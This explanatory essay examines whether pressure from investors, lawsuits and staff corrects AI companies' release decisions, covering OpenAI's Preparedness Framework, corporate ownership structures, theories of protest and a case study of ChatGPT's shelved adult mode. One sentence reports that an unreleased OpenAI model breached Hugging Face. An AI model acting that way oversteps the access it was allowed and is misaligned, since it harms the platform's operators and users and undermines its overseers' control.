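# Whether pressure from investors, lawsuits and staff reliably corrects AI companies' product decisions

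## How AI companies decide what to release, and who can push back

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, release new AI models and features many times a year. A product decision is a company's choice to release, delay, restrict, change or withdraw one of them. Some of these decisions carry risks for users or the public, and investors, people who sue and employees sometimes object. If the company then changes its decision in a way that lowers the risk, the change is a correction.

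Whether objectors can get a product decision corrected depends partly on when they learn of the risk and partly on what powers the company's legal form leaves them.

### From testing to release

OpenAI sets out its release procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version covers every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that the company plans to release, as well as major changes to models already in use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish their own frameworks, with different committees and thresholds.

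The procedure starts with automated tests. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined wrongdoer could get out of it. OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance. If the model scores above them, it may have reached "High" capability, meaning that it would significantly increase an existing danger, such as someone building a biological weapon. If doubt remains, the company can commission slower work, including laboratory studies and attacks on the model by human experts.

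The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also examines a report that describes the planned safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

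OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the decision. That person may accept the remaining risk and decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The group's objections are therefore advice, and their effect depends on the people who receive them.

The board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the board to approve each release beforehand.

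In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and does not deploy a model whose risk exceeds what it considers acceptable. OpenAI continues monitoring models after release, and may first learn of a problem from software, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist.

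Both documents concern severe harm. The newer one gives the example of a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and leaves persuasion to other company policies. These steps would largely not apply to a chatbot that fosters emotional dependence, or to ChatGPT's sexually explicit "adult mode", which OpenAI shelved. Neither document specifies who must review the risks of such products or who can stop their launch.

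A rival's behaviour can also affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

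These rules are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and external use. The separation matters to anyone who wants to object to a release, because a model can do damage before it is released.

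### Where staff, investors and courts come in

The table shows what each group can typically know and do as a decision advances. The entries for staff follow OpenAI's rules where those cover the point.

| Stage | Staff | Investors | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Those on the project see results and can object to colleagues | Usually know nothing of the results | Rarely involved, since a claimant normally needs an actual or imminent injury |
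| Safety review | May request a summary of the results and of the committee's recommendation | May learn something if they have a seat on the board | Rarely involved |
| Executive and board decision | Can report a breach of the rules, appeal to directors or threaten to leave | Can lobby directors, or replace them if they have the votes | Can in rare cases order a halt |
| After release | See complaints and incident reports | See news coverage, sales and lawsuits | Hear claims for harm and can compel the company to hand over documents |

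Employees tend to know the most when a correction would be easiest, but they have no vote. Their access is also limited, since OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information from the summaries. Courts can compel a company to act or pay, but they usually intervene last.

Lawsuits over harm from a product mostly rest on product liability law, which requires companies to pay for harm caused by defective products or missing warnings. The prospect of these costs may make a company more careful, an effect called deterrence. Some claimants try to involve the courts before anyone is hurt. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

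### How ownership changes investors' leverage

Shareholders in an ordinary listed company elect the directors and can replace the board if enough of them agree. Founders of technology companies often avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds well over half of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half at Alphabet, Google's parent. Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting, sue the directors or sell their shares, but they cannot expect to win a vote that the founders oppose.

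xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now belongs to this group as well. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and controls, acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX then went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A shareholder worried about Grok therefore owns a stake in rockets and satellites too, and the share price is a blunt way to express an objection to a chatbot.

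A privately funded company has fewer owners, and they negotiate their rights by contract. A large investor may obtain a board seat, regular financial information or a veto over certain transactions. Private shares are harder to sell than listed ones, so an investor's influence tends to peak when the company needs new money. OpenAI remains private, though it filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 without having settled the timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In November, after a delay, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, The Standard, 2026).

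A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable product. Outsiders have little power to challenge directors' decisions under it, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it and courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested choice.

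Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that has been publicly listed since 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public purpose, elect four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

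The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue to enforce Anthropic's public-benefit duty. Under Delaware law, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares was worth about $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold applied.

Investors without votes can still decline to provide more money. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep, but they would also make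 it easier to ignore shareholders who asked for more caution.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove. Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring on conditions, including that the directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. This is a strong formal check, but its independence is limited because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began.

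A nonprofit board has lost such a contest before. In November 2023, under an earlier corporate structure, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to a failing organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an employee resigns or a shareholder sells their shares. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, arguing or voting.

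Exit is simple, but it carries little information, since managers cannot tell from a falling share price which product worried investors. Voice can be specific, but it takes effort and may bring retaliation. Hirschman also observed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways kept performing poorly despite competition from lorries, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining to the railways.

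The same may happen in an AI company. A safety researcher who resigns in protest loses access to the next set of test results, and a replacement may be less inclined to object. An investor who sells for ethical reasons needs a buyer, who presumably has fewer ethical concerns. But a believable threat to leave can make managers listen, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Hirschman thought that loyalty gives voice time to work by delaying exit.

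Contracts and pay affect the choice too. Most people who held Anthropic shares before the listing cannot sell all of them for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders cannot for up to 365. The Tech Portal noted, however, that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Lawsuits are harder to place in this scheme, because a user who sues may have already stopped using the product but is also asking a court to order a change that complaining did not achieve.

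### Four measures of reliability

It is easy to find cases where a company gave way to pressure, and almost as easy to find cases where it did not. How reliably pressure produces corrections can be measured in four ways: hit rate, timing, lag and durability. A hypothetical case shows how these measures work.

Alder, a fictional AI company, makes five risky product decisions in two years, and someone objects to each. One is a feature that tells patients how much medicine to take. On 1 March an engineer warns in writing that it confuses adult and child doses. Alder launches it in May. In July a child falls ill after a wrong dose, and on 1 September the company restricts the feature to doctors. The following March, after reporters have lost interest, Alder opens it to everyone again. The company also cancels a voice-cloning tool before launch, three weeks after one of its lawyers objects, and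 never revives it. Alder releases the other three products unchanged.

The hit rate is the share of contested risky decisions that the company corrected, here two out of five, or 40%. Timing is whether the correction came before or after the harm. The company corrected the voice tool before any harm and the medicine feature afterward. Lag is the time from the first documented objection or harm to the correction, which was three weeks in one case and six months in the other. Durability is whether the correction lasts once attention has moved on. The voice tool stayed cancelled, while the restriction on the medicine feature lasted six months.

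A good result on one measure can hide a bad one on another. If Alder had corrected all five products, but each only after someone fell ill, its correction rate would be 100%, even though the corrections would have come too late to protect the first people harmed.

### Why the hit rate is hard to know

The child's illness reached the newspapers, so an outsider would know of only one contested product at Alder and one correction. Pressure would seem to have worked 100% of the time, but always after harm. If a journalist later uncovered the three objections that failed, but not the cancelled voice tool, the figure would fall to 25%. Neither figure is close to the real one. If the engineer's warning never came out, the medicine feature would also seem to have been corrected in two months instead of six.

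Real companies leave similar gaps. OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major deployment, though it may shorten or redact them. That promise doesn't cover products that never launch. An employee whose manager rejects a concern in a meeting may have no written record of it, and many people have reason to keep quiet.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on the responsible use of AI in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The interviewees most often described employers that acted only under outside pressure, above all from damaging press coverage. Many said that their work could be a "taboo topic", and important concerns often went unvoiced or were dismissed. Given the choice, the interviewees allowed the researchers to record only 11 of the conversations, and several asked to check the written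 notes to make sure nobody could identify them.

Successes also went unseen outside the companies. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models due for release, sometimes at some risk to their careers, and their findings led the companies to set up full-time teams. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. If a company fixes a product because of such a question, the prospect of outside pressure has changed its decision, but no public count will include the case.

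The interviews date from late 2019, before ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited some participants on the recommendation of others. They did not count product decisions, so the study cannot show how often pressure succeeds. It does suggest that public cases probably omit both failures and successes, in proportions that nobody has measured. For a known case, it is easier to establish when a correction came and how long it lasted, because launches, injuries and withdrawals are usually dated.

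## Three answers to whether the pressure works

Nobody knows how often pressure corrects AI companies' product decisions, so people who disagree about it argue mostly from incentives. Some expect companies to change course because lawsuits, resignations and worried investors cost too much to ignore. Research on protest suggests that companies do so when a harm is public, clearly their responsibility and cheap to fix, and that quieter objections fail. Others think the strongest pressures on an AI company, including those from its own investors, push it to release products.

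Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best arguments against each one come from people who partly support it.

### Pressure works because ignoring it is expensive

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI researchers were scarce, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield (2020) developed this remark into an argument in *Activism by the AI Community*, where he surveyed six years of campaigning by people who work on AI and examined why some of it had succeeded.

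Belfield's main explanation comes from the study of labour disputes. One side has bargaining power if it can make disagreement harmful to the other side and can withstand the harm to itself. Unions have often used this power to raise pay. Belfield applied this reasoning to disputes about what a company builds, using five factors that labour scholars had identified.

| Factor | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | What might change it |
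|---|---|---|
| The company's products | Helps staff: the products need constant upkeep, and companies that serve the public fear bad publicity | Little, in the next few years |
| The rules of bargaining | Helps employers: few staff belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements are common | Legal or financial help for staff, or new union and competition laws |
| How the work is done | Helps staff: skilled people are hard to replace, and a skeleton crew cannot keep things going | A shift from research towards routine implementation |
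| The job market | Helps staff: specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign of shortage | More graduates, unless demand grows as fast |
| Willingness to act together | Helps staff: fairly high | A larger and less close-knit workforce, or better organising |

In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Collective threats had also worked. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. That June, Google announced that it would not renew Project Maven, a military contract that thousands of its employees had opposed.

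These cases show that staff can win, but Belfield chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often staff win. He also mentions open letters against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies, which had produced no clear result. Two Google employees who circulated a letter against a censored search engine for China described fighting one project after another as "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

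Staff can also persuade managers without threatening them. Belfield compares AI researchers to the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Recognised experts tend to have most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people in charge, and when policy is still at an early or technical stage. If the same is true inside a company, an objection raised during testing should have more effect than one raised just before launch. Belfield expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became more political, but not to disappear.

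The argument that staff can correct companies depends on skilled workers being scarce. Belfield expected more people to train in AI and could not tell whether demand would keep up. He did not consider that AI might do some of the work. By 2026, as Ramakrishnan observed in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose AI models had started to serve as programmers and research assistants. If companies come to need fewer people, most resignations will harm them less, although losing a few leading researchers might still hurt.

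Lawsuits can also make a risky release more expensive, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law allows people to claim compensation for wrongful injuries. Weil starts from the fact that AI developers create risks that fall on other people. A government cannot tax these risks as it can tax carbon emissions, because they are much harder to estimate in advance than the damage from a tonne of carbon. But if a model does cause harm, a court can often trace it to a particular company and order that company to pay.

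Weil relies on deterrence, arguing that the "expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" has to shape companies' decisions. He would also make developers buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could not afford a policy could deploy its model only if it persuaded its investors to provide the money instead.

Weil's case for liability is largely a plan for changing the law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that current US law cannot handle catastrophes, since no company could pay for one. So he proposes extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded that companies might respond by preventing the small accidents and doing little about the large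 danger. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which he would again defend liability as the central pillar of AI governance.

Ramakrishnan relies more on existing law. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, already applies to AI developers. He thinks it is flexible enough to cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, fails to protect from theft or publishes for anyone to download. He would also make it easier to sue. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, he would let a jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it had done wrong.

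Neither lawyer gives investors much of a role. A company's need for money gives investors influence but does not show that they would use it to urge caution.

All of this assumes that somebody finds the risk and that the objectors hear about it. But Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, and he calls reliance on liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". The problem is unusually serious in AI because the companies have most of the expertise and information. People who sue may also have trouble finding expert witnesses, because many independent testers used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and need their cooperation to examine new models.

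One reply is to penalize companies for ignorance as well. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages when a company had failed to look for a harm or to hire independent evaluators. Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends protecting whistleblowers so information can come out even when the company and the state are both reluctant to act. She was writing about biased algorithms, but the same reasoning applies to dangerous models. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and independent experts or officials to check that they do.

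### Companies yield only to visible crises

A company facing a protest can compare the disruption it would suffer by refusing with what it would lose by conceding. The political scientist Joseph Luders used this comparison in *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010) to explain why some targets of the American civil rights movement gave in while others fought back.

A target gives way when the protest does it a lot of harm and conceding would do it little, and resists when the reverse is true. When both would do a lot of harm it wavers, and when both would do little it tends to follow the people around it. Its response depends on how it perceives these harms. Erin Beth Turner and Gianluca De Fazio explain in their summary of the theory that this means examining third parties such as the media as well as the protesters.

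An age check on a chatbot is usually a small concession for an AI company, but delaying its best model is a large one. An engineer's private memo causes little disruption. By this reasoning, the company would probably accept the age check after a scandal and ignore the memo.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the management scholar Brayden King argued that boycotts threaten companies indirectly, through the media. He studied boycotts of US companies that newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation and sales had already suffered.

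Boycotts work less through lost customers than their organisers tend to assume. King explained in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that a typical boycott has little effect on sales. People keep buying what they are used to, even from companies they criticise in public. Some boycotters were never customers, such as the animal rights activists who boycott KFC. Media attention was the best predictor of success, ahead of the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying. Boycotts with more coverage also caused larger falls in share prices, which is one way a public scandal can affect investors.

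If attention is what hurts a company, the company can try to outlast it. With so many boycotts in the news, King thought that companies might do better to "wait it out". They can also try to repair their image without changing the product. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied how boycotted companies defend themselves with "prosocial claims", meaning expressions of commitment to values society approves of. An AI company makes such a claim when it answers a complaint with a pledge about responsible AI, but the pledge doesn't correct anything unless the product also becomes safer.

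King and McDonnell (2015) found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* that companies with a socially responsible image were more likely to be targets of boycotts. They argue that this image raises expectations and so makes bad behaviour more noticeable, and that activists choose reputable companies to get more attention for their cause. As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be more exposed to bad publicity than a rival that has promised less.

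Evidence about AI is similar. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) covers the responses to 1,060 cases of harm involving AI. The most common response, in 541 cases (51%), was a public statement from those responsible, and in many of those cases it was the only response the public saw. Companies discontinued the product in fewer than 8% of cases, and compensation was about as rare. These figures don't measure how often pressure works, because in many cases nobody may have asked for the product's withdrawal, and a company that repaired or restricted a product had not discontinued it.

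Cost also seems to matter. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found quick changes where harm was tangible, easy to attribute and cheap to remedy, but little change where harm was still only expected and the demands threatened core interests.

The word "only" is the hardest part of this view to defend. King, and Pi and colleagues, relied on public sources, which miss corrections that companies don't announce. A lawsuit or a resignation can also be expensive without making the news.

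Supporters of the view can answer that there may be far more failures that never became public. They can also cite evidence from inside companies. The practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed would have known of some unpublicized successes, but they mostly described reactive employers that held nobody accountable for harm and gave staff little incentive to prevent it. Some of those employers, however, had begun to look for problems before anyone complained. Although this was not yet widespread in 2019, it is a reason to say "mostly" rather than "only".

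### Pressure on balance favours release

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

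The signatories wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not believe that specially designed corporate governance could change this. About half a year earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, but he was reinstated.

They also argued that the companies knew far more than anyone else about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. However, many had signed broad confidentiality agreements, and some feared retaliation. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

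- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with financial benefits that a person has already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

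The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. They also hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce the risks, so they thought outside pressure could be useful. But they complained that the people who knew most could not speak freely.

Some of this has changed since 2024. California has passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar one. The financial incentives remain, and the signatories' argument about them is stronger if competition adds to those incentives.

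Weil, who otherwise has high hopes for lawsuits, gives an example of competitive pressure that liability may not correct. Suppose that Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up with the leading companies. OpenAI is then under pressure to move faster and take less care, and it releases a model that harms someone. A court probably wouldn't hold Meta responsible, even though its decision helped cause the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for such pressure by setting conditions under which the company may relax safeguards in response to a rival.

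In 2026 Ramakrishnan described developers as "already racing" to build AI far more capable than humans, and warned that lawsuits could make them race faster. If a company causes so much harm that paying for it would mean bankruptcy, it has little left to lose from causing another harm before the case reaches judgment, while a risky new product might earn enough to save it. Economists call taking that risk a "gamble for resurrection". Ramakrishnan notes one restraint on the company, that a jury deciding whether it was negligent might hold the later risks against it.

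Investors may push in the same direction. Anthropic will struggle to meet its computing commitments without much higher sales or more money from investors, and new products are an obvious way to get both. Ordinary working habits also add to the pressure. Rakova and colleagues cite earlier research on organisations that reward growth and revenue, and on software development methods based on releasing basic versions quickly.

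Staff do not always push for caution either. Those who own shares gain when the company grows. The OpenAI staff who helped secure Altman's return had the bargaining power that Belfield described. The dispute was not about a particular product, but it showed that employees who are hard to replace can defeat a check on management as well as strengthen one.

The influence of users is harder to determine. If they behave like the customers of boycotted companies, few will leave when a company rushes out a risky release, but that would not show that users reward haste.

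This view is weakest where it treats investors as a single force for speed. Shareholders also lose money from scandals and large court judgments, and someone who plans to own shares for ten years may prefer a delay to a disaster. The effect of the pressure "on balance" is also hard to judge, because there is no common scale for weighing a resignation against a funding round. Companies also sometimes hold products back, as OpenAI did with adult mode.

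The best reply is to look at which products companies hold back. A company may shelve a minor product to free staff and computing power for its main models. The correction then makes one product safer and helps the company develop the others faster. A long delay to its most valuable model, while rivals kept releasing theirs, would be much harder to explain that way.

### What each view predicts

Many cases fit more than one view. For example, if a company adds a safeguard after newspapers report that its chatbot injured someone, the case supports both the view that pressure works and the view that only crises lead to corrections. The views are easier to tell apart when a correction comes before any harm, when nobody outside the company is watching, or when investors openly take a side. The writers above did not make every prediction in the table; some extend their reasoning.

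| Question | Pressure works | Only visible crises count | Pressure favours release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do investors restrain or hasten releases? | They restrain releases that could lead to lawsuits, resignations or lost funding | They pay little attention until a scandal affects the share price, then ask for restraint | They hasten releases, especially when the company needs money or a rival is ahead |
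| Do lawsuits act before harm? | Yes, because companies take precautions when they expect to pay | Rarely; most changes follow an injury that made the news | Rarely, and a company facing ruinous claims may take greater risks |
| Do staff objections stop launches? | Often, if the objectors are hard to replace and act together | Only if the dispute becomes public and the company can concede cheaply | Seldom for a main product, because critics leave or stay silent and other staff want growth |
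| Do harms outside the news get corrected? | Yes, if they create legal risk or drive staff away | Mostly not | Only if the correction does not slow the company down |

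## Why OpenAI shelved the adult mode of ChatGPT

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Its advisers, employees and investors had objected to the plan before any customer had tried the feature. The decision fits the view that pressure works, but OpenAI was also having trouble building the feature, cutting back on other products and considering a stock market listing, while a rival was facing a scandal over sexual images.

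Most of the details come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Their accounts make it fairly clear who objected and when the launch dates slipped, but not who made the final decision or why.

### From announcement to retreat

OpenAI had been considering whether to allow sexual content since at least May 2024, when it published a document on how its models should behave. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said this did not mean that OpenAI was trying to create AI pornography.

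On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced eight outside advisers, researchers and other experts who would help define healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. He wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most of its restrictions.

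The post surprised many of OpenAI's staff and executives. It also drew public criticism, and Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI had a commercial reason to try an adult mode. Fortune (2025) noted that sexual content had been a top draw for AI tools since 2022, but that the companies that offered it early had run into legal trouble and harmful abuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Altman suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue.

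OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on the project, and the members unanimously opposed it. OpenAI had already told them that it would go ahead despite their concerns. It had never offered them a veto. While setting up the council, it wrote that the members would advise on product decisions but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

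In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* lists the company's examples of this work, which included a more intelligent chatbot with a better personality. OpenAI added that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". The Decoder called the delay indefinite, but Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, wrote in mid-March that the company hoped to launch in about a month.

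On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. It did not yet have enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP they had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*.

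OpenAI therefore shelved adult mode about eight to twelve weeks after the council objected, depending on when in January the briefing took place. At least one employee had objected even earlier.

### What each group objected to

The advisers mainly worried that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to use the feature whatever OpenAI did to keep them out. One adviser warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some users had already died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

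According to The Decoder, employees also warned that some people might use the feature compulsively or ask for increasingly extreme material, and that conversations with a chatbot might replace real friendships and romances. Staff questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Business Today reported that the issue had contributed to this person's decision to leave.

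Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, also opposed the feature. Her team shaped the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and how OpenAI enforced them. She said she had warned that the feature would harm users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February.

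OpenAI says Beiermeister sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any objection she had raised. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the newspaper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. TechRadar found the timing "difficult to ignore" because the dismissal came soon after she had spoken up. The timing raises questions, but it does not show why she lost her job. Her objection did not stop the project at the time, since OpenAI told its advisers in the same month that it was going ahead.

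According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and that OpenAI could sell to businesses.

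Many people want such a product. About one in five American adults have used an AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to a survey cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. But smaller companies already served this market, and the revenue would have been small compared with what OpenAI hoped to earn from businesses, some of which might not want to buy from a company known for erotica.

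The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is possible, since OpenAI depended on its investors, not its advisers, for money. But neither The Next Web nor Business Today mentions any investor who threatened to withhold funding or vote against a director. It is also unclear how many investors complained, how much of the company they owned and when they complained.

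### The age check and its 12 million errors

The objection about minors is the only one that anyone has put a number on. OpenAI uses software to estimate whether a person is over or under 18 from the way they use ChatGPT. At one point this software was misreading about 12% of minors as adults, the Wall Street Journal reported. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. The calculation is short:

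100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors a week whom the software would treat as adults.

This figure depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that about 100 million users are minors. That would be roughly a ninth of all users, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a total of more than 900 million a week. But OpenAI has to guess its users' ages, so it cannot count the minors exactly.

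The error rate may also have changed. Later reports, based on the Financial Times, put it at more than 10%, and each percentage point represents a million minors. The Next Web took the later figure to mean that the software misjudged about one in ten of all users. That would be a different measurement, because it would include adults who would have been denied access because the software took them for children.

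The calculation also assumes that the minors in OpenAI's tests resembled those who use ChatGPT. A 17-year-old is presumably much easier to mistake for an adult than a 13-year-old, so the real rate would be higher than 12% if the tests included too many younger children and lower if they included too many older teenagers.

Many of the minors whom the software mistook for adults would not have looked for an erotic conversation, and a check of identity documents would have stopped some of the others. Business Today expected OpenAI to make users verify that they were over 18, but The Next Web described a system that relied on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. The estimate of 12 million therefore covers minors who could have passed the software, and far fewer might have used the feature. But it leaves out those who would have borrowed a parent's account or learned to write like an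 adult, the kind of evasion that the advisers expected.

OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Both statements could be true without resolving the objection, because even a 1% error rate, far lower than the one reported, would let a million minors through each week.

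OpenAI could have made the software stricter, so that it treated more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then have turned away more adults. With about 800 million adult users, each additional 1% mistaken for children would have been 8 million people, some of them paying customers. A stricter check would therefore have made the feature safer but less profitable, and investors already thought the profits too small.

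### Other reasons to drop the feature

OpenAI might have shelved the adult mode even if nobody had objected. For each explanation, the table lists the evidence to expect if it were the main one, and what might then bring the feature back.

| Main reason | What one would expect | What might bring the feature back |
|---|---|---|
| Objections from advisers, staff and investors | OpenAI drops the feature after they object and addresses the harms they named | Research that eases their worries |
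| Trouble in training | Repeated delays while work continues | A model that passes its tests |
| Retreat from side projects | Other minor products go too, whether or not anyone objected to them | Spare staff and money |
| Planned share listing | OpenAI avoids anything that might put off buyers of its shares | A completed listing |
| A rival's scandal | Other companies also back away from sexual content | Fading public attention |

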